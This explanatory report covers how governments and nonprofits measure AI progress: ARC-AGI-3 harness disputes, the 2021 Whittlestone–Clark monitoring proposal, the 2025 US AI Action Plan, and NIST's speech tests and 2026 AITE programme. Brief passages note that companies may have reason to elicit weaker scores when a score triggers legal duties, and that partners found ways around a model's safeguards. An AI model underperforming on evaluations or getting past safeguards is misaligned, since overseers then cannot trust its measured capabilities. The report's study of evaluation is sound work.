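# Government-convened measures and standards for tracking AI progress

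## What it means to measure AI progress, and why governments take part

Measuring AI progress means rating what artificial intelligence systems can do, with a number or a place on an agreed scale, and tracking how the ratings change as companies release new systems. Companies take these measurements to guide development and to advertise the result. Academic researchers take them to find out what the systems have learned. Governments use them to help decide, for example, whether to restrict a product or warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack. Public bodies now working on measurement include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies.

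A government may want to know the current level of AI capability, its rate of change, or its likely level at some later date. One good test, run once, can establish the level, which is enough to decide whether a model on sale today needs safeguards. Measuring the rate requires running the same test under the same conditions on at least two dates, and officials can use the result to judge how soon a rule or a test will become outdated. A forecast requires a rate and the assumption that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. Governments need some forecasts because passing a law or setting up an agency can take years, but forecasts are the least reliable of the three, and any error in the measured level or rate carries over into them.

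Capability means what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it properly, as distinct from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a computer virus but nearly always refuse. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

Benchmarks become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, lists nine entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between September and November 2026 that all score exactly 98.5% on the nonprofit's oldest test. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which inflates the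 score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example. The foundation's older puzzles encode colours as digits, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each digit in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. The usual defence against contamination is to keep test items hidden, as NIST does in its blind tests.

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and computing budget so that a test shows what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. For example, a high mark in a bar exam is good evidence of legal knowledge but weaker evidence that the candidate could run a trial.

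### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and an AI system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap a little above human efficiency. A system that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 therefore gets 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. At launch, the best of the four frontier models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

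By September, scores depended on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, stores its memory and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on an adapted one. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one. The following series shows results for OpenAI's models on the foundation's hidden tasks.

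| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(In March the foundation described its official setup as having no harness at all, and in September it wrote of a "Standard harness", so the third column is one test only if nothing else changed along with the name.)

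The adapted harness grew out of OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, which had puzzled the company's staff. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the score to the setup. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing those two settings raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

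Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The adapted figure better shows what a model can do when properly set up, which is the question behind most worries about misuse. An attacker will leave the model's memory on. But adaptation can go too far. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. A good part of that 97.1% is surely due to the researchers' work. OpenAI's adapter is a milder case, since it consists of general features that any customer can use.

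The choice of harness also changes which model ranks first. Faisal put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness, at 81.2%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results table, which does not label the setups, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. An official who asked in November which company led could have received either answer from this one benchmark.

Differences in test setup distort measured rates of progress more than measured levels. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its score of 99.9% was widely compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 92 points. The technology site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that this compared an adapted score with a standard one, and added that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. The like-for-like gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

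The scoring rule also distorts the measured rate of progress, even when the conditions stay fixed. Because the formula squares the ratio, a system that halves its actions from four times the human number to twice that number gains about 19 points on a level, while one that halves them from twice the human number to parity gains 75. The human "100%" that often appears beside the AI scores is on a different scale. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the rule applied to the models.

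ARC Prize's own forecast proved wrong within half a year. Before the launch, its staff expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even when they solved a game. But ARC Prize found that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting on the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Frontier models either fail to learn how a game works or learn it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Such a benchmark is of little use for forecasting, because scores stay near zero until shortly before they approach the top.

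A jump on one benchmark also doesn't establish a jump in general ability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated. TNW noted that Astra scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad index of AI ability, the same as the previous model. ARC Prize declined to call the ARC-AGI-3 result human-level general intelligence because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

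### What there is to agree on

A metric is a quantity and the rule for expressing it. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, used horsepower to explain why shared metrics are needed. If carmakers had never agreed on it, one could advertise an engine of 100,000 "foxpower" and a rival could advertise one of 700,000 "flypower". Clark also warned against relying on any single number. A face recognition system with a good average score may still do very badly on one group of people.

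OpenAI reported its results in ARC Prize's own metric, but the two organizations disagreed about the measurement procedure, meaning everything that testers must hold fixed for two scores to be comparable: the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the budget. The choice of tasks matters even within one benchmark. With the same official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

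In January 2026, NIST published a draft voluntary guideline on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models, wrote it. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

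A formal technical standard is a document that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts after drafting, comment and a vote. Its wording is exact enough for an outsider to check whether a test conforms. Following it is usually voluntary until a contract or law refers to it. A legal threshold is the value of a measure at which a duty begins to apply, such as a duty to report a model to a regulator.

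Governments that agree at one of these stages may still disagree at the next. Two governments can accept the same metric and procedure but set thresholds far apart, because setting a threshold also means judging how much risk is tolerable and who should pay to reduce it. Companies' incentives may change as well. A company has good reason to elicit its model's best performance for a public leaderboard, but if a certain score triggers a costly legal duty, it has a reason to elicit less.

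### Who brings what

Companies have their models, often months before anyone else, along with internal results and knowledge of how each model works best. OpenAI's staff were able to find the two settings because they knew how they had trained the model. But companies are also grading their own work. According to TNW, the magazine *Fortune* found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The reported rate at which the model invents facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and a rival's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. Some edits favoured the rival, and OpenAI said that most evaluations carry a few points of noise. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI added that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. These factors may well explain all the edits, but a government would still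 be unable to rely on a five-point difference between two companies' models.

Academics and nonprofits contribute methods, and their reputations do not depend on any one model's sales. ARC Prize's testing policy is an example of how a nonprofit can protect its independence. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, staff with an interest in a company stand aside from decisions about its models, and three outside professors review the methods, though not each result. To test a commercial model, however, the foundation must send its hidden tasks through the company's servers, and it admits that some may leak. Money is also a constraint. The policy caps a run at $10,000, while ARC Prize reported costs of roughly $17,000 to $50,000 for each of its Astra runs.

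Officials have legal powers that can make access mandatory rather than voluntary. They also hold secret information, including what real attackers try and where they fail, that no university could put into a published test. And they know which decisions are pending. Without officials' involvement, researchers tend to measure what they can score automatically, and ministers' questions can seldom be answered that way.

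### Should a public body convene them?

The economic argument for a public convener is that a shared measure is a public good. Everyone can use it at once, whoever paid for it, so each company has reason to let the others pay. The second argument is that developers would otherwise be marking their own work. ARC Prize's *Benchmarks Matter*, a 2025 submission to the White House's science office, combined the two in a proposal for a federal benchmarking hub, which would maintain a portfolio of tests, report regularly to policymakers and draw on outside organisations for expertise. ARC Prize has an interest in the proposal, since it is one of the organisations the hub would draw on. There is a precedent for such testing by government. Saurabh Mishra, one of the creators of Stanford's AI Index, said in an interview with Stanford HAI that NIST had already been comparing competing face recognition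 systems for racial bias and had found problems in every one. Mishra added that such tests were rare in other areas of AI.

However, public bodies are slow. If a benchmark took two years to negotiate, models could saturate it before anyone signed the agreement. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on its draft guideline. OpenAI's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between its July and September releases, which were 55 days apart.

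Political pressure on public testers is harder to measure. A public tester answers to a government that may want its national companies to look strong or a foreign rival to look dangerous. ARC Prize argued for the hub partly as a way to secure American leadership in AI, a goal that could conflict with impartial testing. Ray Perrault, another of the AI Index's creators, described a similar problem in 2020, saying that people who want more public money for AI have an incentive to choose figures that show underinvestment, while others have the opposite incentive.

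Another risk is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. NIST's draft draws on CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations, so companies help shape the rules by which others will compare them, though it is hard to see where else the experience could have come from.

These objections apply more to some tasks than to others. Slowness would seriously hamper an agency that tried to write every benchmark itself. It matters much less for reporting rules, since a requirement to name the harness beside the score would have been as useful in November as in March. Openness helps guard against pressure and capture by letting outsiders rerun a test and detect a biased result. But full openness is only partly possible, because a test whose items are public soon becomes contaminated, and one built on official secrets can never be published.

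## The 2021 proposal that governments monitor AI development

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Three of the report's recommendations were about tracking milestones, meaning achievements that would represent or foreshadow a large leap in what AI can do. Recommendation 10 was for the council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI to monitor developments, report regularly to senior officials, revise its list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to watch for milestones in other countries. Recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed of their general progress, including the chance of reaching a milestone soon.

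Officials had asked researchers at workshops and meetings how a government would recognise a milestone. Some researchers expected single systems to take on broader and messier tasks, and the report's example was a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others looked for one method to replace several specialised ones. The rest named particular technical obstacles, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, as when a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Large language models have since achieved this, and a government that watched only for the robot would have missed most of the progress since the report. The council attached no scoring rule to any of these milestones, so two officials could easily have disagreed about whether one had been reached.

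In 2016 most AI researchers, including those at companies, published their findings. The council also warned that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made the companies more secretive.

Little seems to have come of the recommendations. The subcommittee had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Education, but no public series of milestone reports followed. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 according to the House Science Committee (2026), created an interagency committee to coordinate federal AI research. Its metrics were for evaluating the agencies' own programmes, not for tracking the technology. In 2025 the White House gave the subcommittee the new task of recommending quality standards for scientific data.

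### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

In August 2021, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) set out a much fuller plan in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark had left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, a statement to a US Senate committee, Clark (2022) also listed posts as co-chair of Stanford's AI Index and member of the National AI Advisory Committee. So Clark had a stake in a company that the proposed monitors would test, and soon afterwards he was advising the government that would employ them.

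"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" argued that governments were repeatedly surprised by technologies that researchers had developed in the open for a decade, such as deepfakes and the face recognition that spread through private firms like Clearview AI. Officials learned about AI mostly by convening experts, which in the paper's view was too slow and haphazard. Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, and they could use the numbers that AI researchers were constantly producing in the same way.

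Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Monitoring several trends would also let officials compare them. For example, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, a government could put more money into cyber defence.

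Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI products already on the market. They wanted tests like *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by improving its system. In 2019, NIST published tests of more than a hundred face recognition systems. But these were occasional audits, and companies update their products continually, so a system that passes one audit may later fail. Whittlestone and Clark therefore proposed continuous testing. Where no suitable test existed, the government would pay for one, such as a set of recordings of regional accents for checking speech recognition.

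Governments would also track research, partly through bibliometrics, the statistical analysis of publications, which shows where researchers are putting their effort. Computer vision, for instance, accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020. Benchmark scores would then show whether the effort was producing results. Combining scores from related benchmarks could answer questions that no single benchmark could. For example, ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. One variant contains photographs that AI systems are unusually likely to misclassify, and another contains cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If scores rise on the original but not on the variants, the systems are becoming more accurate without becoming more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

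Robotics was the hardest area to track because physical tests are expensive and results from different laboratories are hard to compare. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a contest for robots that pick items off shelves, then ended it. Whittlestone and Clark believed the company was disappointed with the progress.

The proposed early-warning system would rely partly on tracking inputs such as computing power. A language model's capability depends heavily on how much computation its developer uses to train it, so a government that knew who was using the most would know roughly who was about to build the most capable systems. Monitoring data would also have more routine uses. Regulators could check that a product still met the rules after an update. Officials could publish rankings of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, similar to the Energy Star label on American appliances. Research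 funders could look for fields where scores were rising quickly but few people were working, and for fields with many papers but no improvement.

Governments would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as the datasets and search tools, while universities and contractors did much of the technical work. Whittlestone and Clark argued that keeping control inside government would make the results fit policymakers' needs better, give the state staff who understood the technology, and let officials reuse the tools when their questions changed. They suggested starting with small pilots, each tied to a decision some department had to make. They listed eight, including a national record of harms caused by AI and a count of AI systems in use in each sector, but gave no costs.

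The proposal also limited government testers to what an ordinary customer could see, which looks surprising now. They would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This limit made the plan easier for companies to accept, including Clark's own, but it also meant that officials would not learn about a dangerous capability until it went on sale.

### Monitoring without the government

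Part of this work was already under way at Stanford University, whose AI Index has compiled figures on research, investment, benchmark scores and legislation in an annual report. Terah Lyons, who had helped run the White House subcommittee in 2016, co-wrote the 2021 edition. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a review by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute of how the UK government could monitor AI, praised the Index for publishing its raw data but noted that a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Whittlestone and Clark worried that the organizations hosting such projects can't compel anyone to supply data and may not last as long as a government office.

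Clark tried out the research-tracking half of the proposal within months. *Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021) combined a map of the scientific literature with benchmark results for three technologies: recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras, identifying speakers by voice, and generating images. The work was done at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), not in a government office. But a US intelligence research agency had run a similar programme, FUSE, from 2010 to 2017, as CSET's *Upgrading AI Measurement for the 21st Century* acknowledged. FUSE aimed to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents, but did not use benchmark scores.

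By the time the Ada Lovelace Institute published its review in July 2023, AI development had become secretive, as the White House had warned in 2016 that it might. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March without disclosing its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The research group Epoch AI kept a database of more than 500 models, but it had to estimate what companies did not publish and could not see unreleased models. A plan that relied on public papers and customer access would by then have missed the most important systems.

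The institute therefore wanted the UK government to use powers that no university has. The government could require companies to report computing power and other details in a standard form, and promise confidentiality to companies that shared commercial secrets. The institute proposed three pilots to start at once: a national record of AI harms, regular data on the use of computing power, and a request that companies tell the government before starting a large training run. In June 2023 Whittlestone and Nikhil Mulani had similarly outlined a voluntary scheme for companies to share capability tests and computing plans with the British government. Later that year the UK founded AISI, which tests frontier models and reports on their trends.

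The institute also doubted that benchmarks alone could guide policy. AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring project, had concluded that performance scores did not give policymakers a suitable picture of what AI could do. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) went further and proposed linking data on how businesses build models into products, how people use them, and what goes wrong, so that governments could trace harms to their causes.

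### The American plans of 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a national AI plan. ARC Prize replied in March with its proposal for a federal benchmarking hub. It separately urged the government to work with outside benchmarking organisations, much as the National Science Foundation and other agencies already fund AI research. Together, the two ideas kept the 2021 division of labour, in which officials would choose and interpret tests and outsiders would build them.

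The AI Action Plan, published in July and archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes some earlier ideas. Its section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" directs NIST, including CAISI, to write guidelines so that federal agencies can test AI systems themselves. The section also provides for research into measurement, places to try out AI in realistic settings, and meetings between agencies and researchers at least twice a year. The plan also assigns CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. It directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, much as Recommendation 11 urged nine years earlier. It does not include a central hub of the kind ARC Prize wanted or a list of milestones.

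Three weeks later, *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argued that the government should do more than observe AI progress. AI companies work to raise their scores on prominent tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% at its launch in 2024 to 25% within months. Companies choose tests with commercial value and academics choose tests they can publish, so nobody has much reason to build one for, say, the resilience of the electricity grid. IFP proposed a new federal office called TELOS that would commission such tests from outside experts and publish leaderboards. One test might require AI systems to predict from early data which drugs will succeed in late-stage clinical trials. IFP estimated that a one-year pilot would cost $50 million, half for five tests at $5 million each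 and half for workshops, outside experts and about ten programme managers.

This is a good way to direct research, but it makes monitoring less reliable. If companies improve at whatever the government measures, a rising score no longer shows how fast AI is improving in general. An office that wanted to do both would need to advertise some tests and keep others hidden.

### What exists in 2026

NIST and CAISI have put much of the Action Plan's testing programme into operation. In a March 2026 briefing to outside advisers, NIST (2026) described agreements that let CAISI access companies' models before and after release and try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI also chairs a task force on national security testing that includes the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Other parts of the older proposals have advanced less.

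| Proposal | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Milestone reports to senior officials (2016) | No public series |
| Continuous testing of products on sale (2021) | CAISI and AISI test leading models; CAISI publishes comparisons with Chinese ones |
| Contests to measure progress (2021) | NIST planned a first deepfake-detection challenge kit for September 2026 |
| Statistics on AI use by sector (2021) | The US Census Bureau surveys firms |
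| Tracking of AI's effects on jobs (2021) | The Action Plan called for a research hub in the Labor Department |
| Data on computing power (2021, 2023) | Epoch AI and others publish private estimates |
| Access before release (2023) | CAISI has voluntary agreements with some companies |
| Federal office to commission tests (2025) | Still a proposal |

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, assessed all 103 of the plan's recommendations using public evidence up to 27 August. It counted seven as complete, meaning that an agency had published the required output, 54 as partly carried out, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify. Model testing was among the areas that had advanced furthest. In May 2026, Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking for shared metrics and continuing checks on the public sector's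 use of AI, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

### Can public bodies keep the staff and the access?

Funding for measurement lagged behind the technology for years. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, a memo to American policymakers that cites the 2021 paper, criticized the stagnant funding for NIST's AI work and recommended an increase of $15 million over the 2023 budget, three times what NIST had requested. By 2026 IFP was asking Congress for at least $84 million a year for CAISI alone. It estimated that continuous monitoring and testing would cost $13.7 million and that developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but they suggest that the modest pilots proposed in 2021 would soon have grown.

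Hiring may be harder than funding, because the people who can test a frontier model can also get a job building one. In the March briefing, NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster. The Federation of American Scientists thinks ordinary government offices can't solve this problem, and its *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory outside the civil service that could compete with industry for staff. Such a laboratory would probably recruit better people, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted the expertise inside government, partly to keep it close to decision-makers.

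Access to models has turned out better than the 2021 paper assumed. CAISI tests some models before customers can buy them. However, companies provide this access under agreements rather than a general legal duty, and a company could become less cooperative if an unfavourable result threatened to delay a release.

### Does more measurement lead to better policy?

*Gender Shades* supports the idea that publishing a measurement can change a company's behavior. After two researchers published theirs, IBM changed its product without any new law. But embarrassment works best on faults that a company is willing and able to fix, and a company may be less willing to limit a model's ability to find security flaws, because customers also pay for that ability.

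Governments could also measure the wrong things. In *Catherine Aiken's Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, Aiken objected that benchmark scores, patents and investment had come to define AI progress. She argued that governments should care instead about whether research makes people more prosperous and secure. CSET, where Aiken worked, relies on those same indicators and had published Clark's pilot. The Ada Lovelace Institute feared that governments relying on benchmarks alone would fund tools that perform well on tests but do little for society.

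The 2021 paper and the institute's review both use a comparison with inflation, but the comparison leaves out that the inflation figure is useful because a particular institution has to respond to it. A central bank usually has an inflation target, an interest rate it can change, and a duty to explain itself when it misses the target. No official had a comparable duty to act on an AI score when Whittlestone and Clark were writing, though they did warn of a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government".

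That is close to what happened in Washington in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the federal government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. IFP was arguing for a bigger CAISI budget, so it had reason to stress the failure, but if it is right, a lack of information was not the problem. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's new system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found that CAISI played only a minor part in that decision and in the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

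The Wilson Center likewise found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's results in purchasing or in protecting critical infrastructure. Some use may be secret, since CAISI passes findings directly to national security agencies. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that governments without a monitoring system would be taken by surprise and make hurried rules. By 2026 the United States had built much of such a system, but it still seems to have been taken by surprise and to have made hurried rules.

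## NIST's blind tests and the statistics of benchmark scores

In a blind test, developers do not see the questions before their AI systems have to answer them. NIST began testing competing systems in the late 1960s with automatic fingerprint matching, and NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* reports hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then. Many of these evaluations used the common-task method, in which a public body sets one task, hides the test data and scores all entrants by the same rule. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of this kind open to general-purpose AI models. A few months earlier, it had published a report on how far a benchmark score holds beyond the questions that produced it.

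### How speech researchers came to share a test

In autumn 1986, researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, met to plan common tests of their speech recognition systems. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, chose the recordings and analysed the results. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) records that only the research company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University entered the first round, in spring 1987. Each system had to transcribe 100 recorded sentences and another 90 spoken live by three people.

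The laboratories had no agreed way to count mistakes. BBN's system wrote San Diego as two words, while the official word list had it as one. Carnegie Mellon's sometimes returned "CITRUS-1", apparently its label for one pronunciation of "citrus". A scorer that required exact matches would have marked both as errors. BBN, Carnegie Mellon and Texas Instruments each gave the Bureau their own scoring software. The Bureau combined the best features into one program and distributed it for the October 1987 tests.

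The main measure was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words, and *N* the number of words in a correct transcript. Suppose someone says "find reports of fatal air crashes" and the system writes "find the reports of fatal hair". It inserted "the", substituted "hair" for "air" and deleted "crashes". The correct transcript has six words, so these three errors give a rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words.

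Even this simple count is biased. The scoring program lines up the two texts in whatever way gives the lowest penalty, so some wrong words match correct ones by chance. Pallett described how a researcher named Hunt simulated a very poor system. Hunt's figures imply a true word error rate of about 181%, but the program would have reported about 154%. The bias was negligible for a good system. The program therefore made bad systems look better than they were and would have understated their later improvement.

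The Bureau also guarded against what people now call contamination by keeping part of the recordings back for future tests. In 1988 it turned out that eight of the twelve speakers in the June test also appeared in recordings that laboratories might use for training. The researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

Once systems did well on one kind of speech, DARPA's programme managers usually moved on to a harder one. The lowest error rates from successive tests therefore go up as well as down.

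| Year | Kind of speech | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Read sentences, about 1,000 different words, fixed grammar | about 6.5% |
| 1994 | Dictation, unrestricted vocabulary | 7% |
| 1995 | Business news on the radio | 27% |
| 1997 | Telephone conversations | 35.1% |
| 1997 | Radio and television news | 16.2% |
| 1998 | Radio and television news | 13.5% |

The 1994 figure comes from Cambridge University's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*, which adds that the best systems had error rates of about 15% on an easier dictation task a few years earlier. The telephone results come from ISIP, an academic speech-processing group. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% to 13.5% within a year, a reduction of one error in six. This is the closest the table comes to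 a clean measurement of progress. The lowest error rate in 1998 was higher than the lowest in 1987, so comparing only those two figures would wrongly suggest that speech recognition had got worse.

These scores guided decisions. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an article by NIST staff, the 27% from the 1995 pilot was encouraging enough for the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of speech and text for researchers, to start acquiring rights to a large collection of broadcasts. NIST then built its 1996, 1997 and 1998 tests from that collection.

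NIST also tested whether the differences between systems were statistically significant. IBM had the lowest error rate in 1998, at 13.5%, but the test found no reliable difference between its system and those of Cambridge and LIMSI, a French laboratory. Reaching 13.5% took about 2,000 times the length of the recording, or nearly three months for an hour of news. NIST ran a separate contest for systems that took less than ten times the length of the recording, and the winner's error rate was 16.1%. Reporting both figures let readers see how much more computing the lower error rate required, which many AI leaderboards don't show now.

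In 1992, NIST began applying the common-task method to search engines at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Entrants search the same collection for the same queries, and people judge which documents are relevant. The traditional score is mean average precision. Suppose two documents in the collection are relevant to a query, and a system ranks them first and fourth. Precision, the share of results so far that are relevant, is 1/1 at the first relevant document and 2/4 at the second. These average to 0.75 for the query, and the system's score is the mean of these averages over all queries.

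In 1998 TREC included a task that combined search with speech recognition. Systems had to find stories in about 100 hours of news broadcasts in response to 23 queries. A group at the University of Massachusetts scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with computer-made ones. To NIST's surprise, search quality declined only slowly as word errors increased. Error rates based on names predicted search quality best, presumably because someone looking for news of Hong Kong needs the transcript to include "Hong Kong" but not "the". So the word error rate, which had worked well for measuring transcription, was a rather poor predictor of how useful a transcript would be for search.

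The scores also overstated how well systems would work in everyday use. Another ISIP page puts error rates in the field at two to four times those in an evaluation. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) still found that systems with impressive benchmark results struggled when people used them for different purposes. NIST had tried to keep up by widening the tests. Its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists rounds from 2002 to 2009 that added meetings, speech in Mandarin and Arabic, and the task of working out who spoke when.

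### The AI Technology Evaluation of 2026

NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July. In the old speech tests, laboratories received the recordings and ran their own systems on them. AITE is closer to the test described in NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* of 2019, which was for software that spots activities in video, such as a person opening a car's trunk. Entrants could send NIST their software, and NIST ran it on its own hardware with data the entrants never saw. AITE likewise keeps its data in an isolated testing environment.

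Participants join as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that outsiders cannot get, along with a meaningful task, and learns how well leading models do on it without having to run an evaluation. A model provider submits an AI model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST publishes every submitted system's results with the name of the organisation that sent it.

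The three initial tasks all involve images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, each is a basic version of a task that NIST plans to make harder as models improve.

The quantum task concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and may serve as parts of a quantum computer. Operators tune them by adjusting voltages, largely by trial and error. The model sees part of a diagram of a dot's electrical response and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. NIST calculates the correct probabilities with an algorithm, and four experts independently checked the labels. The score for an image is the mean of the three squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. If the correct answer is (0, 1, 0) and the model gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.02.

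For the genomics task, the model is given a picture of DNA sequencing data from a small region of a human genome, along with a list of variants, places where the DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. It must decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST scores it on the average of two error rates, how often it accepts a list with a mistake and how often it rejects a correct one.

In the public safety task, the model gets three frames from a staged video, mostly filmed from a distance, and says whether they show an emergency. NIST combines missed emergencies and false alarms in a weighted score:

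score = P(miss) + β × P(false alarm)

NIST weights a miss at 1 and a false alarm at 20, and assumes that 1% of real footage shows an emergency, so β = 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980. With at most 3,000 sets of frames in the test, a single false alarm would add more than 0.66 to the score. These weights are strange because an emergency service would presumably rather have a dispatcher look at a few harmless pictures than miss a fire. NIST may have printed the two weights the wrong way round, in which case β would be 4.95. Either way, the weights reflect a judgement about which mistakes matter more, and a city and an airport could reasonably choose different ones.

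By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entrant, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows the score a system could get without looking at the images.

| Task | Test items | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score without looking |
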